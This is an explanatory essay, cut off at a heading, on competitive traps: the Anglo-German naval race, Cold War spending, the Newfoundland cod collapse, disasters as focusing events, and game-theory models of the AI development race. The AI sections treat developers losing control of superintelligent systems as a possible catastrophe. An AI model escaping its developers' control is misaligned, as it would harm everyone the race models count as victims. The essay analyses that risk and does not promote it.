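In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. It carried ten 12-inch guns, when earlier battleships typically had four, and its steam turbines let it reach 21 knots instead of 18. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the ship wiped out Britain's existing lead by making older battleships obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and Britain responded with a much bigger programme.

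Maurer (2014) counts 29 British and 17 German capital ships launched between 1906 and 1912. The budgets come from 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914 Armament Policy*.

| Spending (£ million) | 1904 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| British navy | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| German navy | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| British army | 29.2 | 28.3 |
| German army | 36.6 | 78.3 |

All this building changed the balance very little. In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24, a ratio of about 16 to 10. In 1914 Germany had 26 of the new type and Britain had between 37 and 45, depending on the count, so the ratio was between 14 and 17 to 10.

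Britain could pay for the naval race more easily than Germany could. It taxed incomes and wealth, and in 1909 its government proposed higher taxes on both, which set off a constitutional crisis. Germany's central government depended mainly on taxes on consumption and borrowed the money for half of its dreadnoughts. In 1909 landowners defeated a proposed inheritance tax, which helped bring down the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow. In 1912 the treasury secretary resigned rather than accept another increase in naval spending.

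Winston Churchill, who took charge of the British navy in 1911, wanted to convince Germany that it could not win the naval race. Britain would build two capital ships for every one Germany added to its programme. Churchill wrote privately that this would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war".

Churchill also proposed a "naval holiday", in which both countries would start no new battleships for a year. By his figures, the version he offered in October 1913 would have saved Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. German leaders refused. Tirpitz feared that the idea would help opponents of naval spending in the German parliament. British critics worried that repeating the offer would make Britain look tired of the race, a serious concern in a war of attrition.

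On 6 February 1913 Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that he had no objection to a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German ones "for the next few years", according to a summary in The Spectator. This was a small concession, because his original goal of a German fleet two thirds the size of Britain's was a ratio of 15 to 10. For a German fleet of 26, the difference is about three British ships. *Germany and Britain*, on Papers Past, reports that the German government also hurried to reassure supporters of a bigger navy through a semi-official newspaper. In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz was still asking for 150 to 200 million marks more, partly to make the fleet readier for a sudden offensive.

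### Where Germany's money went

Huntington lists the naval race as petering out in 1912. Shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911, but Germany had not run out of money for weapons. Its army budget rose by £26 million between 1912 and 1913, an increase larger than the navy's entire budget, and the government introduced its first national taxes on wealth.

According to Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Germany began to put its army ahead of its fleet in the winter of 1911–12. The expensive fleet had failed to win Germany the concessions it wanted in the previous summer's crisis over Morocco, and Russia was rebuilding its army. The cost of battleships therefore mattered mostly because Germany now wanted a stronger army more than a larger fleet. Germany's army law of 1913 prompted France to extend military service from two years to three, and in July 1914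 Russia's parliament approved a large expansion of its own army.

War broke out weeks later. Stevenson thinks that the land race contributed more directly to it than the naval race did. But the naval race made the British government and public readier to fight Germany, and it left German naval leaders pessimistic. In October 1913 Tirpitz feared that his whole policy had been in vain and, according to his biographer Patrick Kelly, thought that Germany might have to gamble on a war, a choice that the simple model leaves out.

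### Argentina and Chile settle

Argentina and Chile disagreed about where their border ran through the southern Andes, and in the 1890s both bought warships in Europe in case they had to fight over it. The purchases strained both treasuries. Argentina was still recovering from its 1890 debt crisis, and Chile abandoned the gold standard in 1898 when fear of war set off a run on its banks.

British banks had lent to the governments of Argentina and Chile, and British merchants traded with both countries, so Britain had its own reasons to prevent a war. With help from British diplomats, the two countries signed a set of agreements, the *Pactos de Mayo*, in May 1902. They gave up the four large warships they had on order and agreed to buy no more for five years without 18 months' notice. They also promised to submit future disputes to arbitration. That November King Edward VII, whom they had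 already accepted as arbitrator, divided the disputed territory between them.

This case best supports the idea that exhaustion can lead to peace. The cost of the race gave both governments a reason to talk, and the boundary award removed their main reason for racing. The wish to save money, on its own, would probably have led only to a pause.

Even so, the limits on warships did not last. Brazil ordered dreadnoughts a few years later, Argentina ordered two in 1910 to match them, and Chile followed in 1911. Argentina and Chile did not go to war. Britain bought the two ships Chile had given up in 1902, and Japan bought Argentina's two and used them against Russia in 1904 and 1905.

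### What did the arms race cost the Soviet Union?

Estimates of how much military spending burdened the Soviet economy in the 1980s vary enormously, because the government hid most of that spending and planners rather than markets set the price of a tank.

| Source | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Official budget before 1989 | 2–3% |
| Figure that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1989 | 8–9% |
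| CIA estimates | 15–17% |
| Highest outside estimates | 25% or more |

The official Soviet defence budget left out most weapons purchases and research, and nobody now takes it seriously. The United States was spending about 6 per cent of its output on defence. If the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, as the CIA thought, the Soviet Union would have had to spend about 12 per cent of its output to match American spending.

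Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that the Soviet Union's relative economic decline made retreat hard to avoid. Growth had slowed since the 1970s, and the price of oil, a major export, collapsed in 1986. Robert English, in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), gives more credit to a generation of reformers who no longer saw the West as an enemy and whose ideas Gorbachev adopted. Admirers of President Reagan, such as Peter Schweizer in *Victory* (1994), think American rearmament and the Strategic Defense Initiative forced an already weak Soviet Union to give in.

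Timing is a problem for the argument about American pressure. *Reagan and the Russians* (Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, 1994) argues that Soviet military spending did not rise sharply in response to Reagan's build-up, as it should have if that build-up was bankrupting the country. Gorbachev made the deepest cuts after American spending had begun to fall. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million soldiers without asking for anything in return.

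Economic decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted relief, but probably not why they chose that way of getting it. Gorbachev's predecessors faced much the same burden and kept spending. North Korea has kept competing with its neighbours for decades while spending, by American estimates, more than a fifth of its output on its armed forces. A different Soviet leader might have kept competing for years, at the expense of Soviet consumers.

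### When does a stalemate hurt enough?

In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and later work, the political scientist William Zartman argued that such pain makes rivals willing to settle when they reach a "mutually hurting stalemate". Neither can win by escalating, both find the deadlock painful, and both can see a possible way out. Argentina and Chile fit this description well in 1902, but Britain and Germany did not fit it during their naval race, because Britain was winning and Germany still had hopes for its army.

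Critics such as Marieke Kleiboer, in *Ripeness of Conflict* (1994), say that observers can recognise this moment only afterwards, because they judge whether the stalemate hurt enough by whether the rivals went on to negotiate. Zartman replies that the stalemate lies in the parties' perceptions, so researchers can look for evidence of it before talks begin, for instance in what leaders say. He also treats it as a condition for negotiation, not a guarantee of it.

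That answers the charge of circularity in principle, but leaders have good reason to hide the evidence. In a war of attrition, a government that admits it is suffering gives its rival a reason to hold on, so outsiders may see few signs of it until one side has already decided to stop. Suffering can also make leaders less willing to stop, since a leader who has asked for great sacrifices may find it hard to admit that they achieved nothing.

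Cox (2010) argues in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* that a rivalry can end only after at least one side has failed badly both abroad and at home, which strengthens those who want peace and weakens their opponents. Egypt began to change course after Israel defeated it in 1967, but Israel did not respond until the 1973 war had shaken its confidence and its economy had weakened. They made peace in 1979. Syria also moderated its policy after 1967 but never reached a peace treaty with Israel, so even failure both abroad and at home is sometimes not enough to end a rivalry.

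### Borrowed time and recovery

Outside backers can prolong the contest by helping competitors pay their costs. If backers cover half of each rival's costs in the simple model, each rival pays 2.5 a year instead of 5 and is half as likely to give up at any given time. The contest then lasts 20 years on average. Each rival still spends 50 of its own money, and the backers spend 100 in total, so together they spend 200 on a prize worth 100. Lenders did something like this for Germany's navy, and investors do something similar for AI companies that spend more than they earn.

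Exhaustion can also wear off. After Japan defeated it in 1905, Russia was too weak to threaten Germany or Austria-Hungary, and their generals found it harder to argue for larger armies. From 1909 good harvests filled the Russian treasury, and the government spent much of the money on rearmament. Its army spending rose from £57 million in 1909 to £76 million in 1913. New railways, planned with France, were to carry its troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917 or 1918. This recovery alarmed German generals, and by the summer of 1914 some of them preferred to go to war at once rather than fight a stronger Russia a few years later.

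## Does it take a catastrophe?

A competitive trap can end without a catastrophe, as duelling and Alaska's race for halibut did. But disasters have led to some of the strictest rules competitors have accepted, and near misses to a few weaker ones. Whether rules follow depends on what people had prepared, who is left to act, and how much harm was done. Sometimes a disaster ends a competition by destroying what people were competing for.

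### The cod that ran out

Fleets fished for cod off Newfoundland for almost five centuries. In the 1950s they began to use factory trawlers, which could stay at sea for months and freeze hundreds of tons of fish. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign ships took about 80 per cent of it, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

Until 1977 the cod fishery had the same problem as the fish farmers' lake, on a much larger scale. Then Canada extended its control of the sea to 200 nautical miles from the coast. This put most of the cod under one government that could limit every boat, which in theory should have ended the trap.

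But the government didn't know how many cod there were. Its scientists relied heavily on commercial trawlers' catch rates to estimate the stock. Trawlers could find the remaining shoals with sonar, so catches stayed high while the stock shrank. In 1989 an internal review found that the fisheries department had overestimated the stock by as much as 100 per cent. Inshore fishermen had reported that cod were becoming smaller and scarcer, but ministers kept quotas high to protect jobs. Just outside the 200-mile line, European fleets took five times their international quota of cod, flounder and redfish between 1986 and 1991.

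The spawning stock fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992, a drop of at least 93 per cent. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* puts the remaining stock at 1 per cent of its peak. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery for two years. About 30,000 people in the province lost their jobs, or 12 per cent of its workforce, and its population fell by a tenth over the next decade.

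The closure lasted 32 years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that from 2004 fishing killed less than 5 per cent of the older cod each year, yet the stock did not grow for long periods. One reason was that capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991 and never fully recovered. The assessment also links the wider collapse of marine life in the area to extremely cold water, so overfishing was not the only cause.

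The commercial fishery reopened in 2024. By the start of 2026 the spawning stock had reached an estimated 542,000 tonnes, about a third of the 1962 figure, although scientists calculated the two numbers differently. The department now rates the stock as healthy, with a 70 per cent probability. In June the government raised the commercial catch limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes.

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the healthy rating comes mostly from changed benchmarks. The official assessment partly supports this, acknowledging that the stock's rating has tended to improve more than the amount of cod justifies. But it also estimates that the spawning stock grew by 60 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the new total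 catch, including recreational and foreign fishing, at more than 65,000 tonnes. Government scientists estimate that a catch of roughly that size carries a 44 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. In the neighbouring northern Gulf of St Lawrence, cod have been in the critical zone since 1990, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026).

Many of the fishers had meanwhile turned to shellfish. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium* reports that the province's total landings were worth C$277 million in 1990 and C$321 million in 1995, C$181 million of it from snow crab. Retraining programmes did little to reduce the number of full-time fishers. By 2008 some fishers worried that they were overfishing crab and other shellfish too.

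### When a disaster leads to new rules

Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, in a theory of how governments come to act. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon saw policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that might solve them, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds power. Policy change becomes possible when the three come together. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea to events that are sudden, rare and harmful, that affect a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time.

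Most opportunities for reform after a disaster come to nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention can shift quickly, while a workable proposal takes a long time to develop and win acceptance. Advocates who start drafting a proposal after the disaster are usually too late.

The *Exxon Valdez* disaster shows how preparation can help turn a catastrophe into reform. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, after Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill laws for more than a decade. The cause was obvious, and bills already existed. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, requiring new tankers to have double hulls.

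School shootings in the United States get a lot of attention but seldom change the law, because each side explains the problem differently and offers a different solution. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after a disaster some groups try to widen the debate while others try to contain it. A single event is often not enough to bring change. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods which suggests that opportunities for change open as experience of a problem builds up. They add that some laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

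This research is mostly about one country whose legislature can bind everybody. Where competitors answer to different governments, somebody also has to bring those governments together, as happened after the *Titanic* sank in April 1912.

British law based the number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, so the 46,000-ton *Titanic* needed only 16. It carried 20, with room for about half the people on board. Extra boats took up deck space that shipping lines preferred to leave clear for passengers. About 1,500 people died, and anyone could understand that there had been too few boats. A remedy was also available, since the equipment that lowered the *Titanic*'s boats could have handled more of them.

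In January 1914, 13 countries signed a convention that required a lifeboat place for everyone on board and set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War prevented the convention from taking effect on time, but some countries applied parts of it, and governments agreed on a new version in 1929. A later version still governs merchant ships. Like the hockey players' helmet rule, the convention was easier to accept because competitors had to follow it too.

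Rules made after a disaster can fit that disaster too closely. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, an excursion steamer with a history of instability, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. George Hilton argues in *Eastland* (1995) that the owners had helped make the ship top-heavy weeks earlier by adding lifeboats and rafts in response to the post-*Titanic* safety campaign.

### Why the peace of 1945 outlasted the peace of 1919

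After both world wars, survivors badly wanted to prevent another, and organised advocates already had a plan. An American group began campaigning for a league of nations in 1915, and a British government committee had drafted a scheme for one by early 1918. The Allies drafted plans for the United Nations in 1944 and signed its charter before Japan surrendered. Neither the desire to prevent another war nor the existence of a plan can therefore explain why the results differed.

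| | After the First World War | After the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Kept its own government, with limits on its forces | Allied armies occupied and divided it |
| United States | Stayed out of the League of Nations | Joined the United Nations and kept troops in Europe |
| Economic terms | Germany owed reparations | American aid helped to rebuild western Europe, including West Germany |
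| Nuclear weapons | None | United States from 1945, Soviet Union from 1949 |

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. Allied inspectors reported violations before they left in 1927, but the main difficulty was finding a government willing to punish them. The US Senate had rejected the treaty, and Britain and France were afraid of another war. When Germany brought back conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France protested but did not use force, and war followed in 1939.

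American power is a good explanation for the peace and cooperation in western Europe after 1945. France had reason to fear a German recovery, and American troops made that recovery less dangerous. In 1952 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, which made it harder for any of them to rearm against the others. Nuclear deterrence can't easily explain this, because neither France nor West Germany had the bomb at the time. It better explains why the United States and the Soviet Union, which became rivals as the war ended, never fought each other directly.

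In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), the political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons were necessary to keep the major powers at peace after the Second World War. He argues that memory of the war and satisfaction with its outcome would have been enough. The years after 1918 are a problem for the argument about memory, because the British and French remembered the trenches vividly, and this made them slower to stop Hitler. Mueller answers that almost nobody in Europe except Hitler wanted another such war, and that without him there might not have been one.

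These explanations are hard to separate because there are only two cases and everything in the table changed at once. Occupation alone would have kept Germany from starting another war for some years. But the comparison shows that a terrible war, a widely shared wish for peace and a written plan are not enough to keep the peace unless someone is able and willing to enforce it.

### The Cuban missile crisis

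In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and sent its navy to block further deliveries. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", and in August they signed the test-ban treaty. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to compromise, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and a large public campaign against radioactive fallout was already under way. The talks had stalled over inspections. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered up to three a year, while the United States wanted at least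 seven. The final treaty didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need inspections.

Neither agreement required anyone to give up a weapon. The world had roughly 29,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and more than twice as many in 1986. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,300 to 40,000 in that time. Many in Moscow had concluded that the Soviet Union had to back down because it was weaker, which gave them a reason to arm faster. Testing moved underground, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

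People at the time also did not know how close they had come. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story became widely known only in 2002, too late for the near miss to work as a focusing event.

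### Catastrophes that leave no historians

Every disaster described so far left people alive to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this biases any estimate of risk based on the past. Suppose there are 200 planets like Earth, each with a 50 per cent chance of a vast volcanic eruption that kills everyone nine times out of ten. Eruptions strike 100 planets and leave survivors on ten of them. Of the 110 planets that still have historians, only ten, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their records, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high.

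In general, if *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If nobody ever survives, *Q* is zero, and the records show no catastrophes however common they are.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. If the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent in each of 20 periods, people have a 55 per cent chance of surviving any one period, but only about a one in 156,000 chance of surviving all 20. If the chance of an eruption is 9 per cent, they have about an 18 per cent chance of surviving all 20. Thomas shows that this effect cancels the bias, and that over a long enough record the observed frequency of eruptions is a fair guide to the true one.

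Thomas's argument seems stronger, but its conclusion is reassuring only about dangers with a long record, such as volcanoes and asteroids. The nuclear record covers less than a century, and a new technology has no record.

People can learn from repeated disasters only if they survive each one. Shipping lines could learn this way because no single shipwreck could sink every ship. Suppose instead that it takes three disasters to produce adequate rules, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving nobody able to write them. The chance of getting through all three is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If the risk is 30 per cent each time, that chance falls to about 34 per cent.

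## How does the race among AI developers differ from past traps?

The race to build advanced AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. A navy that built more battleships than its rival was usually safer as a result, but a developer that wins the AI race by neglecting safety could lose control of its system and suffer along with everyone else. If competitors think this is likely enough, each does better to wait, as long as the others wait too.

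By December 2026 the strongest public AI models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were also competing. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from Chinese companies and were some months behind. Companies compete for customers and staff, while the American and Chinese governments compete for power. Most formal models of the race cover only one of these contests.

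### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal article 2016) introduced the model that started this literature. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards the rival.

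Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, so the extra risk costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

s = μ / (en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, though five still run a 60 per cent risk.

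In the model, the risk rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent when two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Arms control treaties, by contrast, worked best when each side could see what the other was doing, because a side that saw its rival keeping a promise had a reason to keep its own. The model contains no such agreement, so a team that learns its rival is close behind only has a reason to hurry.

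The risks come out so high partly because, with *e* at 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

### When waiting becomes the best reply

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, lets disaster be much worse than losing. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, losing −10, losing control of AI −90, and nothing happens if neither side builds. A state that races alone always wins, and two that race have equal chances. If the winner loses control with probability *p*, racing against a rival that waits is worth

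10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p,

which is better than waiting only if *p* is below 10 per cent.

| Chance of losing control | Rival's choice | Value of racing | Value of waiting | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waits | 5 | 0 | Race |
| 5% | Races | −4.5 | −14 | Race |
| 20% | Waits | −10 | 0 | Wait |
| 20% | Races | −18 | −26 | Race |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, and a security dilemma if it is 20 per cent. The switch comes at 10 per cent because losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing control were 99 times as bad, the switch would come at 1 per cent.

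The post quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked, but a state that has lost the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could not retaliate. The post replies that the harm from losing has no effect on where the game switches. That is correct, but the harm does affect how much a state must trust its rival before it should wait. In the 20 per cent case, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to wait. If the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, that threshold rises to 62 per cent.

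The result also changes if the loser's AI can cause a catastrophe too. If each system has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 36 per cent. When the rival races, racing is then worth about −32 and waiting is still worth −26, so waiting is better whatever the rival does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two games in a model for the RAND Corporation that includes the money countries earn from AI before a decisive system arrives. Restraint is easier if careful development earns more during that time. If it earns less, restraint also depends on how soon the system is likely to arrive. Suppose racing raises a country's expected prize by 18 and earns it an extra 2 in every round before the system arrives. If the system has a 50 per cent chance of arriving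 each round, restraint can last when the expected harm from racing is above 20. If the chance is 10 per cent, the harm must be above 36, because racing is then likely to earn the extra money for more rounds before the danger arrives.

### Could a moratorium serve each state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that it could. It models two states, each of which either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and wins has none. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

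If both states make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.2, this raises an evenly matched state's chance from 50 to 68 per cent.

Suppose also that the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better once *C* is above about 0.76. If the rival races, pausing is better only once *C* is above 2.17.

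| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Each state's best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.76 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 0.76 to 2.17 | Do what the rival does |
| Above 2.17 | Pause whatever the rival does |

A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. If *W* is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.23 and 1.22. Greater certainty makes a moratorium harder, and the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86 if σ is 0.1. Unequal rivals can also make different choices. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time on equal terms and *C* is 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does.

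Anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction would put *C* far above 2.17, so on these numbers even unilateral restraint looks sensible. But the model assumes a pause removes all the risk. A pause that took as long but removed only part of the risk would be harder to justify. The team inferred the 15 per cent figure from surveys that asked researchers broader questions.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger. Their examples include President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

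### Is it an arms race?

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI development is not an arms race, because in an arms race one of the parties can win, while here the winner may be the AI itself. Grace compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and fears that Bob will go first.

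People can race even when racing does not serve their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is not a good reason for a city to join in.

The example of the person on the ice may explain why developers who fear AI still build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and both supported calls in 2026 to slow down. Suppose each of two rivals believes that its own system carries a 5 per cent risk and the other's a 20 per cent risk. With the payoffs in the first table, racing is then worth 5 to each if the other waits. If the other races, racing is worth −10.5 and waiting is worth −26, so both race, each believing that it is making the world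 safer.

The term "arms race" also fits badly because Huntington's definition covers states building up weapons, not companies selling software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy. They see a possible arms race in military AI, but spending there is still small. A guest on a podcast summarised by Rodriguez put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

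Hatz still thinks the nuclear comparison is useful. Researchers can borrow its vocabulary for deterrence and stability, and failures such as the Baruch Plan are a reason to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead. The comparison is also a reminder to governments that they once seriously considered giving up control of a decisive technology.

### Is China racing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the United States faces three dangers. First, it could lose the race. Second, the race could start a war, because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and either side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. Taiwan adds to this danger because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Third, people could lose control of AI altogether.

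The race might not lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government would hesitate to bomb the data centres of a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) in effect answers those who would therefore race anyway. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has every reason to stop the leader before it gets there.

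Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in promoting it. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a race.

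Some evidence suggests that China is racing. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan rather than state policy, companies also lead the American effort. The Chinese government's public silence is weak evidence that it isn't racing, since states can hide such programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that China's government has not openly committed itself to the race, and gives little indication of what China would do if the United States sped up. An American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024, and Rendall and colleagues fear that such talk could push China into a race they doubt it has joined.

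### How AI compares with weapons that governments have limited

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper first issued in December 2025, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. The comparisons are one author's judgement, not measurements.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
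| Motives | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Materials are observable | Software is hard to observe, large computing sites less so |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
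| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time to reach a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI is harder to control on most of these points. The count exaggerates the difference, since the first three rows all reflect AI being useful to both armies and businesses. The entry on substitutes is also debatable, because a ban on superintelligence would leave companies and armies with today's AI, which can already do much of what they want.

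**Number of competitors.** Only a few companies are at the frontier, and having few members helped cartels and the gene-splicing biologists reach agreement. But newcomers broke up more cartels than cheating did, and AI already has potential newcomers. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AI as capable as people. Open-weight models let newcomers start from what others have built.

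**Visibility of cheating.** Cheating is harder to detect with AI than with battleships, but easier than with biological weapons. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot tell by looking at the building whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden system.

**Speed.** Governments agreed to ban the use of poison gas ten years after the attack at Ypres, and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. Expectations about AI can change faster than that. In a 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast was that AI had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047.

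**Commercial value.** AI already brings in billions of dollars, whereas nuclear warheads had no market among the public. Companies and governments would therefore each have reason to keep racing even if the other agreed to stop. The slave trade is a closer precedent than the battleship race, because its profits kept it going long after Britain turned against it.

A developer that lost control of a superintelligence could lose everything, whereas a fish farmer who polluted the lake lost only $1 of the $1,000 in damage. This should make restraint more attractive to the developer than it was to the farmer. How much more depends on whether developers expect to share in the disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which a disaster wipes out only the gains of those who took the risk. If skipping safety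 makes development 50 per cent faster, developers in the model choose safety on their own only when the risk of disaster is above about 78 per cent. The people who decide may also see the prize differently from the public. Grace points out that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, but Meta's researchers and investors do.

**Surviving a failure.** Shipping lines learned from the sinking of the *Titanic*. AI developers can likewise learn from failures they can recover from, such as the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But rules to prevent an irreversible loss of control would have to be in place before one happened.

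## Can AI developers be slowed by agreement, norms or law?

AI companies accepted more outside scrutiny in 2026, and Anthropic delayed a model, but by early December no agreement or law required them to slow down together. Several of their leaders had come to support pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities at all frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) without necessarily stopping it.

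In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). None could be confident that the others would pause too.

### What the companies promised in 2026

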